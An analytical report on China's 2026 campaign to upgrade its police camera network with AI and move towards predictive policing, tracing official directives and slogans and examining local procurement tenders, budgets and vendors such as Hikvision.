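# China's 2026 push for predictive policing and local purchases of AI surveillance

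## Background: China's police, its camera network and predictive policing

In 2026 local governments across China were adding newer artificial intelligence to public cameras, while the central government pressed the police towards predictive policing. This means using data to estimate where, when or by whom an offence or disturbance may occur, so that police can act beforehand. Financial Times correspondent Eleanor Olcott (2026) described the campaign in *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, drawing on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people who knew about the contracts.

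According to Olcott, the authorities already use the network for two broad purposes: to reduce street crime, and to suppress dissent and keep society stable. The same camera outside a railway station can help the police catch a pickpocket or spot a petitioner, a citizen who asks higher authorities to redress a grievance, often against local officials. The cameras have also helped with road safety and the response to fires and floods.

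### Who gives the orders and who pays

The Chinese Communist Party stands above the police. Its Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which reports directly to the Party's Central Committee, sets policy for police, prosecutors and courts. Wang Xiaohong, who has run the police as minister of public security since 2022, is also the commission's deputy secretary. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a justice system with almost no room for independent judges or real defence work, and cites an official figure of 418 acquittals in 2024. Someone the police wrongly suspect, whether or not they relied on AI, therefore has little chance of a court correcting the mistake.

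Wang's Ministry of Public Security directs policing nationally. Under it, a public security bureau serves as the police authority in every province, city and county. The *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), in force since April of that year, require the ministry to guide and supervise the camera network, but it does not buy the cameras on most streets. Governments at county level and above must plan and build the cameras on main roads, bridges, tunnels and squares, and pay for them from their own budgets. Operators of shopping centres, schools, hospitals and stations build their own systems to official standards and register them with the county police.

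Local practice varies within that scheme. The Shaanxi Provincial People's Government's *Measures for the Management of Public Security Image Information Systems* (2011) made the police responsible for building and running cameras on city streets and squares. In Changzhou, a city in Jiangsu province, the police and a district government signed the Changzhou Government Procurement Center's *2022 Contract for Intelligent Video Surveillance in Zhonglou District* (2023) as joint buyers.

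As a result, surveillance technology has a very large number of separate buyers. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, in ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. Among roughly 22,000 notices of awarded contracts, they counted more than 8,500 different state and Party buyers. Most were local public security bureaus, and about a tenth were Party organisations. A national order is therefore put into practice only after thousands of offices have each found the money, written a tender (a public notice of what they want to buy, with the specification and budget) and picked a supplier. ChinaFile also warned that what officials propose, and even what they buy, may not show what they install or how well they use it. The same warning applies equally to the 2026 tenders.

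### Stability maintenance

Much of this buying falls under what officials call stability maintenance, the work of preventing and containing protest, petitioning and other unrest. The Party's concern grew after 1989 and through the 1990s, as "mass incidents" (the official term for collective protests, strikes, riots and similar gatherings) became more common. In 1998 the Party set up a central leading group for stability maintenance. It dissolved the group in 2018 and handed the work to the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which also oversees ordinary law enforcement.

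At the lowest level of government, one office can handle both crime and political control. In Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong, the Comprehensive Management, Petitioning, and Stability Maintenance Office bought 300 facial recognition cameras in 2019. In its notice, the office justified the purchase by citing violence, robbery and arson. Elsewhere the political purpose is explicit. ChinaFile found that numerous government documents and media reports used the same sentence to warn that easier travel and communication let people "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally".

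The police keep lists of "key persons" for special monitoring, including former convicts, petitioners and activists. Chinascope's *China’s Surveillance State* (2026), a summary of a Radio Free Asia report, describes a Shanghai man named Zheng whom the authorities had listed. He said that three or four cameras pointed at his home and that they belonged to the city police, the district police and the neighbourhood management.

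### The first-generation network

China installed its cameras under a series of national programmes, which Dahlia Peterson traces in *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (2020). The Ministry of Public Security began in the early 2000s with Golden Shield, which built population databases and tools for monitoring the internet. State media reported that the ministry recorded the personal details of about 1.2 billion people between 2003 and 2006. Safe Cities, which began in 2003, combined policing with traffic management and disaster warnings.

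Two later programmes produced most of the public camera network. The ministry launched Skynet in 2005 with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It is mainly urban and sends pictures from main roads and security checkpoints to police command centres. Sharp Eyes followed in 2015, when nine Party and government bodies jointly ordered the network extended into the countryside, where there were few police. They also wanted existing camera systems connected, and full coverage of key public places by 2020. In Linyi, the city in Shandong where Sharp Eyes began, residents could watch the feeds on their televisions and report a crime with the remote control.

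From the mid-2010s, local police added facial recognition and number-plate reading. For facial recognition, cameras sent video to a central data centre, where software picked out faces and compared them with stored photographs. When a face was similar enough to one on a police blacklist, the software raised an alarm, and the police could send a patrol.

The buyer could choose how similar two faces had to be to count as a match. With a low threshold, police catch more wanted people but also stop more strangers who look like them. Police in Luchuan county, Guangxi, asked for a system with up to five blacklists and a different alarm for each. In 2019 the Party's political-legal commission in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district bought a system that could hold 999 blacklists, each with its own threshold. Number-plate systems also compared each plate with a record. In 2016 officials in one district of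 Jinan wanted a system that would text the police whenever a car entered the district for the first time.

In 2020 the Ministry of Public Security's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes, according to Ryan and colleagues. The ministry was promoting its own technology, so the case is better evidence of how well the system could work than of how well it usually did.

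In ordinary use, facial recognition performed much worse than the publicity suggested. State media claimed that Skynet could scan the whole Chinese population in one second with 99.8 per cent accuracy. But Peterson cites a vice-president of Megvii, one of China's leading facial recognition companies, who said the technology could not run around the clock and would need a supercomputer to scan more than 1,000 faces at a time. Adding facial recognition to cameras that were already installed also tended to produce poorer images or slower responses.

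Many places had little facial recognition. When Chongxin county in Gansu sought nearly 400 new cameras in 2019, its notice listed only five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists. The systems were also badly connected. Thousands of offices had bought them separately, and no single database held all the footage. According to ChinaFile, even a sophisticated tracking system might lose its target at the county line.

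Searching old footage was also slow. The software could retrieve a clip automatically only if the officer already had an image to match. An officer with only a description, such as "a woman in a red hat", had to watch the recordings.

Some of these limits date from 2020 or earlier. Computing has advanced a great deal since then, but the cameras have changed less. Most of the current ones were installed in the mid-2010s, and a person familiar with the business of Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, told Olcott that years of hot, humid summers had damaged them.

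### How many cameras there are

There is no published official count, and the estimates are so far apart that they can hardly be measuring the same thing.

| Estimate | What it refers to | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 million | Skynet cameras in public spaces | State media |
| 170 million, with 400 million more planned by 2020 | The national security network | South China Morning Post |
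| 700 million | All of China | Comparitech |

The lowest figure appears in the South China Morning Post's *“Skynet”, China’s massive video surveillance network*, and Peterson gives the same number for 2018. Another South China Morning Post article gives the middle figure. The figure of 700 million, which many later accounts repeat, comes from Comparitech, a website that compares technology products. The market research firm IHS Markit had suggested that the world would have about a billion surveillance cameras from 2021, and Comparitech placed 700 million of them in China, or roughly one for every two people.

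Part of the gap must come from differences in which cameras each source counts. A camera over a shop till is a surveillance camera but may have no connection to the police. Peterson found no independently verified breakdown of public and private cameras, and no reliable count of those with facial recognition.

The highest estimate, 700 million cameras, also fits poorly with figures for single cities that circulated on social media in 2026. According to those figures, which Chinascope repeats, Shanghai has about 15 million cameras, or one for every 1.6 residents, while Guangzhou has one for every 2.5 and Chongqing one for every 3.5. If the national estimate were also right, Guangzhou and Chongqing, two of the country's biggest cities, would have fewer cameras per resident than the country as a whole, villages included, which is hard to believe. Either the city figures are too low or the national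 one is too high, and none of them deserves much weight.

The government may already have better numbers. In its *Announcement on the Registration of Public Security Video Systems*, the Beijing Public Security Bureau told operators to register existing systems by July 2025 on a Ministry of Public Security website. On the form, operators provide basic information about each system, which under national regulations includes the number and type of its cameras.

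### A network that reacts

Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese governance at Claremont McKenna College, told Olcott that the old system was "reactive" and poor at detecting the intentions of people not already under explicit surveillance.

Matching faces against a blacklist can only show whether someone is already on it. That is often enough for finding a fugitive or a known activist. But it won't flag a man with no criminal record or history of petitioning who decides to attack strangers in the street, though the cameras will record him and the police will probably identify him afterwards. China had a number of sporadic attacks in the years before the upgrade, and Pei thinks they exposed this weakness. Wang Xiaohong issued his 2024 directive on predictive policing in response to the attacks.

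The same weakness matters for political control. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes the traditional authoritarian method as finding out what citizens said or did and then punishing them for it. Human analysts with scattered data could not do much more. A government that could predict what people would do next, and with whom, could intervene before they did it.

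The camera network was mostly used reactively, but officials have wanted to anticipate threats for close to a decade at least. In 2017, police in a Harbin district were trying to buy software that would pick out future terrorists from the whole population. By 2019, Shanghai had a "Public Security Brain", a platform fed by more than 700,000 sensors and detectors and meant to shift police work from emergency response to risk management. The 2026 push is a new attempt at the same goal with better equipment.

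### Three meanings of predictive policing

Officials, vendors and journalists use "predictive policing" for at least three different activities, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

- A behaviour alert flags something that a camera can see now. A man lingers by the railing of a bridge late at night, and the software warns the police that he may be about to jump.
- A forecast for a place or a crowd estimates what will happen somewhere later. A police station works out from previous holidays how full a riverside park will be at nine in the evening, and posts officers there at eight.
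- A risk rating attaches to a person. A traveller arrives in a county for the first time, walks through an area that the police consider high-risk, and no camera sees him leave. The software adds points to his score for the day.

Olcott reports the bridge alert as one of the new cameras' functions. According to ChinaFile, two counties in Gansu asked for the points system in identical wording. The park is a simple, invented example.

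Nearly all the specific functions in the Financial Times report are behaviour alerts, which flag erratic driving, crowds building up, unauthorised entry or a person lingering by a bridge. The report also mentions predicting potential unrest, a much larger claim that these functions do not establish.

Detection is most easily confused with prediction when police monitor crowds. Ryan and colleagues found a procurement document showing that Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, wanted software in 2023 that would "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". Such software detects a crowd that has already begun to form, whereas a forecast would have to identify where and when it would gather beforehand.

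Police don't need cameras to give people risk ratings. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes screenshots of a police system in Hunan that uses hotel check-ins, train and air travel, call records and bank records, and warns officers when a "high risk" person arrives in their area.

The three also go wrong in different ways. A false positive is an alert or risk label for a person or event that poses no such risk. If the man on the bridge was only looking at the view, an officer finds out in a few minutes and has only wasted a trip. A bad forecast sends officers to an empty park, and their commander knows it by the next morning. A mistaken rating can stay with someone from county to county without his knowing that it exists. Ratings are also the hardest of the three to check. If the police stop someone rated high-risk from travelling and nothing happens, they can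 credit the rating, and nobody can show that nothing would have happened anyway.

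## The orders from Beijing

Olcott traces the push to a 2024 directive in which Wang Xiaohong told police forces to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing by adding more advanced AI to surveillance. She gives no title or exact date for it, and no published order appears to match her description. Officials have called for something similar, in much vaguer words, in a series of publicly recorded meetings, speeches and slogans.

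The directive may exist even though no text of it is public. Chinese ministries send many unpublished instructions to their local offices, and one person familiar with Hikvision's business told Olcott that the government had made it "very clear to the companies" that they must put more AI into cameras. But the central authorities have published similar orders before. In April 2015, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a joint opinion on the system for preventing and controlling crime, and Xinhua, the state news agency, published it. Without the text of the 2024 directive, outsiders can't check what Wang required, by what date, or whether local police were free to ignore it.

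### The January 2024 meeting

The most likely starting point is a national meeting of police chiefs on 14 January 2024. According to the three-paragraph English summary on gov.cn, the central government's website, Wang urged the police to protect political and public security, maintain social stability and support economic development. The summary contains nothing about prediction, AI or cameras.

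The South China Morning Post's *China's police pledge to build 'new quality combat capacity'* reports that the meeting decided local forces would make more use of big data to support frontline officers. Police departments across the country then pledged to build "new quality combat capacity", a phrase Wang had coined for modernising the police through technology and innovation. By March 2024, provincial and city forces had promised to get better at predicting and preventing risks.

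The slogan copies "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's name for economic growth driven by advanced technology. Chen Yongfeng (2024), of Henan Police College, writes that the police concept was proposed to follow the economic one. The police slogan's practical content comes mostly from a second formula, "professional + mechanism + big data". Liu Peng (2024), of the People's Public Security University, explains the three terms. "Professional" means training specialists. "Mechanism" means joining intelligence, command and action, so that information quickly reaches officers who can use it. "Big data" means collecting data, cleaning it, keeping it secure and giving it to local police.

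Liu wants the police to gain three abilities, which he calls active discovery, absolute control and rigorous proof. Only active discovery comes close to prediction. Zhou Changming, Zhu Jiaxun and Zhu Bin (2024), of Sichuan Police College, count police equipment as one element of the new capacity, alongside the officers themselves and reforms to how they work. The slogan therefore covers a camera upgrade, but it also covers almost anything else a police chief might want to do, and it is too broad to determine a camera's specifications.

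The South China Morning Post also quotes the police as promising "preventive policing", which is a broader term than predictive policing. Sending out more patrols or settling a quarrel between neighbours is preventive, whether or not software has forecast trouble. Chinese academics do write about predictive policing by name. *The Logical Approach and Risk Regulation of Predictive Policing*, a Chinese paper on national security intelligence, treats it as a main driving force in police intelligence and warns that biased algorithms may discriminate against citizens. But in the published accounts of his remarks, Wang comes no closer to it than calling for better early warnings.

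What the police were supposed to prevent is clearer. The South China Morning Post reports that the ministry's list of risks included:

- phone scams
- offshore gambling
- political rumours
- "harmful" online information
- "disruptive and subversive activities by domestic and foreign hostile forces"

Street cameras would do little against most of these. Police find phone scams in call and bank records, and rumours on social media. The list fits a campaign to use all kinds of data, with cameras as one source among several. It also groups fraud with political opposition, as stability maintenance has long done.

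### Later instructions

In May 2024 the police held their first national conference on public security work since 2019. Xi met the delegates, and Chen Wenqing, who heads the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, gave the main speech. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges modernizing public security work* (2024), Chen told the police to spare no effort in preventing risks, to improve law enforcement and to strengthen the force through reform. Xinhua's English report does not mention AI. Neither does Xinhua's *Senior official urged public security system to contribute more* (2025), which covers a meeting of police chiefs in Shanghai in July 2025. Wang spoke there mainly about supporting economic development and regulating how police deal with businesses.

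These reports do not mention AI, but they are so short that the omission proves little. It does suggest that AI was not what the leadership most wanted to publicise.

The explicit call for AI came from outside the police. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang introduced "AI+", a policy for spreading AI throughout the economy and society. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, Li said in his annual report to the legislature that AI could quickly modernise "social governance", a broad term that includes managing unrest. In August 2025 the State Council said that AI+ would include a security system of "pluralistic co-governance", in which people and AI would work together, partly through early-warning systems.

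That arrangement includes grid workers, mostly paid community workers who each watch a small section of a neighbourhood and report incidents through an app. A research unit under the Jiangxi provincial government has proposed using their reports to predict incidents across a city, so police warnings under AI+ may be based on what these workers observe.

Institutions have also filed patents with similar aims. The China Media Project describes one from the Fujian Police Academy for spotting when a build-up of people might become a "mass incident". The software uses data from sound sensors, camera images and official reports, and alerts the police when an incident begins to develop. If it misses one, it goes back over the recordings to improve. This is closer to detecting a crowd early than to forecasting one, despite the talk of advance warning. A patent is also only a proposal, and the China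 Media Project leaves open whether police will ever use all these inventions.

Wang's most direct public statement on technology came on 22 December 2025, at a national conference on police science and technology. The financial news service 智通財經 (Zhitong Caijing, 2025) published an account of it in rough machine translation. He called for police to raise their new quality combat capacity by putting "digital intelligence technology" to practical use. He also asked for better central planning, shared systems, more applications for specific police tasks, and technology under China's own control. This is recognisably the programme that Olcott describes, but the speech came nearly two years after the January meeting and still contained no targets that an outsider could check.

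A new five-year plan might supply them, but no police plan for science and technology from 2026 to 2030 appears to be public. The national fire service, which has been separate from the police since 2018, circulated draft guidance on science and technology for that Five-Year Plan period in May 2026. Its central theme includes "new quality combat capacity" for fire and rescue.

### Whether street violence prompted the push

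Olcott links Wang's directive to the rise in sporadic street attacks, and later accounts state the link more firmly. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which retells her report, says Wang issued the directive "after a string of violent attacks".

The two best-known attacks of 2024 came too late to have started the campaign. On 11 November a driver killed 35 people outside a sports centre in Zhuhai, Guangdong. Five days later a former student stabbed eight people to death at a vocational college in Wuxi, Jiangsu. By then Wang's slogan had been in use for at least eight months, and local forces had made their pledges long before.

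Officials' statements at the time give little sign that earlier attacks were the trigger, though they could have been, since Olcott refers to violence "in recent years" without naming a particular case. The South China Morning Post's list of the ministry's risks runs from phone scams to subversion and does not include lone attackers. Police writers also explain the slogan in other ways. Chen starts from Marxist theory about productive forces, and Ye Jian (2024), of the Nanjing police, describes the new capacity as a way to carry out Xi's statements on productive forces and police work.

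One local pledge gives some support to Olcott's account. Jiangxi's police chief, Yuan Qinhua, promised closer risk management at large events and in mental health services, and the experts Olcott refers to blame the attacks partly on a mental health crisis. But Yuan gave priority to political risks, especially online and at universities.

The November attacks probably changed what Wang emphasised. On 18 and 19 November, two days after the Wuxi killings, he inspected police work in Liaoning, in the north-east. According to the central government's report, *Senior official urges targeting root causes of security risks* (2024), he ordered a comprehensive search for social conflicts and disputes that might become dangerous. Police were to look for solutions and make sure that closing a case settled the quarrel behind it. He also wanted more patrols in public places, better early warnings and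 more "new-quality" capability.

The report does not mention either attack, but the timing makes a connection likely. Most of what Wang asked for has to be done by people. An officer or neighbourhood mediator has to find a man furious about his divorce settlement, for example, and talk to him, and more officers have to patrol the streets on foot. Early warning was one of his requests, but the report does not mention cameras or AI.

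The attacks therefore seem to have added urgency to a campaign that was already under way. Olcott's stronger version could still be right if the directive she heard about was an internal order from the last weeks of 2024, which would fit both her description and the timing of the attacks. Settling the question would require the directive's date.

### Prediction before 2024

The police had wanted to act on forecasts for at least two decades. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) dates the organisational effort to 2004, when the annual meeting of police chiefs produced a plan for a "public security intelligence system". Until then, each branch of the police had collected information for its own cases. Officers often threw away what they didn't need, or kept it from other departments for fear of helping a rival.

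The ministry's remedy was intelligence-led policing, a British model from the 1990s. Officers gather information, analysts turn it into an assessment, commanders use the assessment to decide where to send officers, and those officers report what they find to the analysts. To run this cycle, police created integrated intelligence departments at every level from the ministry down to the county. One Chinese analyst counted 28,000 staff in these departments in 2015. Their assessments combined statistical predictions with information on specific threats, so prediction was already officially part of their work.

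In an October 2016 speech, Meng Jianzhu, then head of the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, quoted an instruction from Xi Jinping to improve the ability to "predict, warn of and prevent" risks of all kinds. Meng told officials to link suspects' movements in real time and look for patterns, so that the police could move from tracing crimes afterwards to anticipating them. He said some places had already turned command centres that used to take calls and send out officers into centres that analysed data and directed police work.

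Xi was equally open about the political purpose. In another instruction, in January 2017, he told the police and courts to put political security first, and above all the security of the regime. He wanted better prediction partly to ensure calm for that year's Party congress. Schwarck writes that later in 2017, shortly before he retired, Meng briefed members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, on using AI to predict threats to social order.

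A 277-page handbook on "smart policing", published by Tsinghua University in 2018, shows how much basic work remained. According to NetAskari, it explains how to combine video, travel records, online messages and phone data. Much of it is about storage and file formats, because searching records on 1.3 billion people could take a long time even if the police managed to keep them all. It also proposed computing a single code for each person from several personal details, so that police could search across databases even for people who had no national identity number.

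Fragmented data is a recurring obstacle in these texts. In 2016 Meng complained of duplicated systems, "islands" of information and a lack of common data standards. In early 2024 the police chief of Pingshan, a county in Hebei, still presented data integration as a systemic change. Wang asked for shared systems again in December 2025.

Prevention was also official policy in the year before Wang's slogan. Xinhua's *China issues work plan for improving police stations* (2023) reports that in a three-year plan released that March, the ministry told police stations to concentrate on preventive duties. In November, Wang promoted "smart public security" at a meeting in Hangzhou, according to Xinhua's *China's police chief urges modernization of public security capabilities* (2023).

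The aim is old, and so is the hope that AI will achieve it. The main change is where AI sits in the equipment. The intelligence departments and the 2018 handbook relied on collecting information in databases, where analysts or software could look for patterns. The upgrade that Olcott describes puts much of the analysis into the cameras and nearby servers. The central government also now wants AI in every sector, so a police bureau that asks for it is following national economic policy as well as police policy.

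### From slogan to tender

Local governments pay for most public cameras, so a slogan from Beijing leads to new equipment only if several offices act on it.

After a national meeting, provinces first make their own pledges. Yuan made Jiangxi's in an article for the newspaper *Legal Daily*. Besides setting out his political priorities, he promised regular investigations of risk factors as the province built a "risk prevention system". He was also a deputy governor of Jiangxi, which presumably helped when the police needed support from the rest of the government. As the South China Morning Post reports it, his article committed the province to a general approach but did not specify the equipment.

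Local leaders have reasons to do more than make a pledge. In his 2016 speech, Meng reminded them that Party and government heads were personally responsible for public order in their areas. He also told provinces, cities and counties to assess regularly whether their crime-prevention systems were working. It is much easier to show an inspector a new command room than a quarrel that never turned violent.

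Next, a city or county has to turn the pledge into a plan. Pingshan's police chief, Song Jiayi, described a shift from passive policing to policing that was "active, preventive, smart, and integrated". Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu, had gone further, with a pilot in which police watched 494 cameras around a residential compound from a central command room. Police there promised to promote the model throughout the city. The pilot suggests how loosely officials used the language of prevention, since watching video does not by itself predict anything.

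Counties that don't know what to plan for can borrow a template. In 2025, a standards society in Zhejiang circulated draft norms for the "future public security bureau" in county areas, with chapters on modern policing mechanisms and big data. Companies are also keen to help. *China's security state sells an AI dream*, a New York Times report by Vivian Wang, describes police officers from across China sitting in a Beijing hotel ballroom while technology executives and government researchers explained how AI could perfect their surveillance. Officers can go home from such events with a product in mind and use the slogan as an official reason for wanting it.

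The plan then needs a line in the local budget, where the police compete with schools, roads and other public spending. The published accounts show no money attached to the national slogan, so a poor county can endorse it and buy nothing. No budget line or tender resulting from the pledges in Jiangxi, Pingshan or Lanzhou appears to be public, so it is unclear whether any of them went beyond the early steps.

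In 2026 Shanghai's police sought to upgrade the software that officers in police stations use to collect and update local information. The stated aims include raising the police's "new quality combat capacity", a phrase almost identical to Wang's. The buyers of another Shanghai system, which automatically labels police data, justify the project by citing the ministry's requirements on big data. In June 2026 the police in Pudong, a Shanghai district, issued a tender for a "digital early-warning and control system".

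This wording is weak evidence that Wang's 2024 campaign prompted the purchase. The station software already existed, and the police might have upgraded it in 2026 whatever the slogan was. Most of the tender's background is about street patrols, faster coordination and making stations responsible for prevention, which fits the ministry's 2023 plan for police stations at least as well as Wang's campaign. The slogan comes at the end of a long sentence about technology and training. Officials who need approval for a purchase have good reason to add the current slogan, whatever their original motive.

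The ministry's requirements on data labels are probably better evidence of central influence, because they concern a specific technical task. The labelling document refers to common rules for creating, updating and deleting labels, so that different police offices can use the same ones. These rules give the ministry only limited control, since they can make separately bought systems more compatible but leave thousands of local buyers in place. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026), by Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei of the research organisation RAND, makes a similar point about AI in policing generally, calling it "a workaround, not a restructuring".

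## What local governments are buying and what they pay

Olcott examined the budgets in 12 of the tenders she reviewed. They ranged from just under Rmb1 million to about Rmb10 million per district (roughly $150,000 to $1.5 million). She infers from these modest amounts that local authorities are adding AI to their existing networks instead of rebuilding them.

She names two of the buyers. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside Rmb900,000 for 175 high-definition cameras with an "intelligent video analysis system" that would recognise abnormal behaviour and send alerts. Police in Datong issued a long list of Hikvision equipment, including AI cameras that can identify a person's gender, posture and clothing. Neither notice appears to be publicly available now, so it is unclear what Yaodu's officials would count as abnormal or how much Datong's police meant to spend.

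Datong's cameras make it easier to find someone in old footage, such as a man in a grey coat who left a station at about six, and Yaodu's send alerts about behaviour, but neither function involves forecasting.

"Abnormal behaviour" may also mean less than it seems to. In November 2025 the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhengzhou University sought new cameras for its east campus. Even the 86 ordinary dome cameras for one outpatient area had to come with "general behaviour analysis", which meant detecting abandoned or removed objects, people crossing a line or entering a closed area, loitering, and crowds. A hospital has obvious reasons to want these functions, and its staff listed them among routine specifications such as infrared range and a built-in microphone. Yaodu's officials may likewise have asked for a feature that was already standard. The same software could still pick out a group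 of petitioners, so the political risk depends on who receives the alerts and what they do about them.

In May 2026 the Yuzhou Public Security Bureau (2026), in Henan, wanted to buy cameras like Datong's for a more routine setting, its vehicle management office. These dual-lens cameras could photograph people and vehicles, analyse their attributes and compare faces with stored ones. The same list included 160 much simpler cameras.

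Industry insiders told Olcott that the first installations were mostly in densely populated parts of cities, including around military facilities and government buildings. This pattern fits both purposes of the network, since most street crime happens on busy streets and petitioners go to government buildings.

### A fuller specification from Shanghai

In a 2023 tender, the Shanghai town of Zhangjiang, which wanted real-time alarms for crowds, sought an "AI Middle Platform", according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute study by Ryan and colleagues. This software would analyse data from the town's existing devices and pass on the results.

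The town already had 2,300 video feeds and a database fed by road cameras, high-mounted cameras, neighbourhood and home security equipment, water-quality monitors and door sensors left over from epidemic isolation. The vendor, ultimately the technology company Baidu, was to build the platform on top of these. The town was therefore buying new analysis for old cameras, as Olcott describes, three years before the Financial Times report.

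Most of the tasks in the document have little to do with dissent. The software was to find illegally parked cars, street vendors, badly parked shared bicycles and businesses that spread onto the road. Its crowd alarms could be sent to Pudong's "City Brain", the district's central system for managing everything from waste disposal to emergency calls. Shanghai media reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police. The town's crowd alarms could therefore end up in a system linked to the police, though it isn't clear whether officers receive them directly.

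The document did not specify what kind of crowd should set off the alarm. This is a serious omission because the rule determines how often the alarm goes off and whom it catches. An alarm for any 20 people standing together would go off at busy bus stops, while one limited to groups of 20 outside a government office would go off less often and mostly catch petitioners. The tender would look the same in either case, and officials could set the rule later without buying anything more.

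Zhangjiang's officials also promised that the platform would "completely overturn" the old way of watching screens and patrolling streets, and that it would enforce some rules automatically. Ryan and colleagues could not establish what automatic enforcement meant in practice, but they suggest that drones might issue tickets, or that the system might find the owner of a badly parked car and send a fine. Officials wrote this before the platform existed, so it is evidence only of what the town hoped for.

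### Other purchases in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, the government of Anting, a town in Shanghai's Jiading district, published an unusually detailed tender, *355-camera upgrade service for the Huangdu area* (2026). It has a budget of Rmb2,143,300 and covers August to December. The town would rent a working system instead of buying cameras. The supplier would provide the cameras, poles, power, fibre-optic lines, storage and servers, find a secure room for the servers, and be paid quarterly.

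The cameras include 146 ordinary high-definition models. The rest are "fully structured", which means they turn their images into searchable records of people and vehicles. (The document's separate lists add up to 359 cameras, not 355.) All the cameras must connect to the Jiading police's image system. The supplier must keep video for at least 30 days, pictures of whole scenes for 90 days, and the records the software extracts from them for a year.

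According to the tender, those records are for searching, watch lists, reconstructing past movements and comparing datasets. These functions are powerful tools for following someone around a town, but they aren't predictive, because each one either examines past data or checks for a person or vehicle already on a list.

The town also published the location of each camera. Most are at road junctions, and others are at schools, kindergartens, banks, petrol stations, food markets, a bus station and the entrances to housing estates. The upgrade in this town covers places people use every day, though a single example doesn't disprove what insiders told Olcott about military and government sites.

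Two of Anting's neighbours in Jiading made similar purchases in 2026. Huating town sought a supplier for a complete public-safety video network. The Zhenxin Subdistrict Urban Operations Management Centre's *Sharp Eyes Project: Rental of 804 Road Surveillance Cameras* shows that the old rural programme's name is still used in a very large city.

Police forces also budgeted for less visible work, mostly connecting systems that officials had bought separately. Shanghai's rail and bus police had a 2026 budget of Rmb4.26 million to connect their video to "City's Eye", a system meant to join up police video and image analysis across the city. In April, the city's airport police sought Rmb1.84 million of hardware to share all their video with the main police information network and link it to the city bureau. Both budgets are well within Olcott's range.

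Maintenance contracts can also include upgrades. In Guangxi, the Beihai Public Security Bureau drew up a contract to maintain its existing systems from 2026 to 2028. The contract also expands software that reconstructs people's movements from pictures taken by different cameras. The number of camera feeds would rise from 3,122 to 9,322, and the number of images the software could process each day would rise from 7.7 million to 24.5 million. The police cite practical need and an assessment by the provincial police, which shows how pressure from higher authorities can affect local spending even without a new political slogan.

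Some AI video purchases are unrelated to policing. In July 2026, Qibao town, also in Shanghai, sought cameras and analysis software for its rubbish collection points. Its budget was Rmb1.38 million, more than Yaodu's for 175 cameras with behaviour alerts. Counting every tender for "intelligent video analysis" as police surveillance would wrongly include purchases like Qibao's.

These sums look small compared with the cost of upkeep. One Shanghai notice, *Frontend Equipment and Infrastructure Operation and Maintenance of the 2025 Video Surveillance System* (2025), lists a budget of Rmb64.1 million, all from public funds. Its project number suggests that it covers Pudong, an exceptionally large and rich district.

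| Place | What officials wanted | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Yaodu, Sichuan | 175 cameras with alerts for abnormal behaviour | Rmb0.90 million |
| Qibao, Shanghai | Video analysis of rubbish points | Rmb1.38 million |
| Shanghai airport police | Hardware to connect video systems | Rmb1.84 million |
| Anting, Shanghai | Five months' service from about 355 cameras | Rmb2.14 million |
| Shanghai rail and bus police | Connection to City's Eye | Rmb4.26 million |
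| Probably Pudong, Shanghai | Upkeep of cameras and related infrastructure | Rmb64.1 million |

Shanghai dominates this list because it publishes long, detailed tenders and is rich enough to issue many of them. A poor inland county's purchases would probably look different.

### Who sells the equipment

Hikvision's name appears throughout Datong's equipment list, but the company did not bid for the work. Olcott found that Hikvision's distributors bid for such contracts instead.

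In a Rmb15.88 million contract published in March 2023, the Changzhou Public Security Bureau hired a company called Zhongdian Hongxin to build and connect video surveillance and supply the whole project. Hikvision appears only in the column for camera brand, so a search for Hikvision in a list of winning bidders would miss this contract and presumably many others.

Manufacturers can still be closely involved. In its specification for the hardware behind City's Eye, the Shanghai Public Security Bureau required bidders to show that the manufacturers of key equipment had authorised them to sell it. The manufacturers also had to send engineers to work on site during the maintenance period.

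Selling through distributors may appeal to Hikvision partly because the distributors have to collect the money. If a county doesn't pay, the distributor takes the loss first. This protection is limited, though, because a distributor with several bad debts may be unable to pay Hikvision.

### What the sums add up to

Yaodu's Rmb900,000 budget works out to about Rmb5,100 for each of its 175 cameras. That figure includes an analysis system and may also include poles, cables and installation, so it is not the price of an AI camera alone.

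Equipment at the camera end made up only 28 per cent of Changzhou's contract. A platform for connecting and sharing video accounted for 27 per cent, connecting other organisations' cameras for 22 per cent, and transmission, fibre-optic lines and maintenance software for the rest. If Yaodu's money were split the same way, about Rmb1,400 per camera would go on equipment on the street. That figure is only an illustration, since a city's contract is a poor guide to a town's.

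Basic AI functions have become cheap, and some published price lists include cameras with them for less than Rmb1,000. An ordinary Hikvision camera that could detect ten kinds of event was Rmb700 on a 2023 price list for a housing estate in Changzhou. A camera from Uniview, another Chinese manufacturer, was Rmb953 on a 2026 list for an office building in Shanghai. It can detect faces, people entering a closed area and the density of a crowd. More expensive equipment presumably does these things better or does more of them, but a list of advertised functions is not evidence of how well they work.

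Cost per camera is even less meaningful when systems are rented. Anting's budget comes to about Rmb6,000 per camera for five months, or about Rmb14,500 a year, nearly three times the Yaodu figure. But Anting's suppliers have to provide storage, servers, power and data lines for that money, and Yaodu's notice may or may not have included these.

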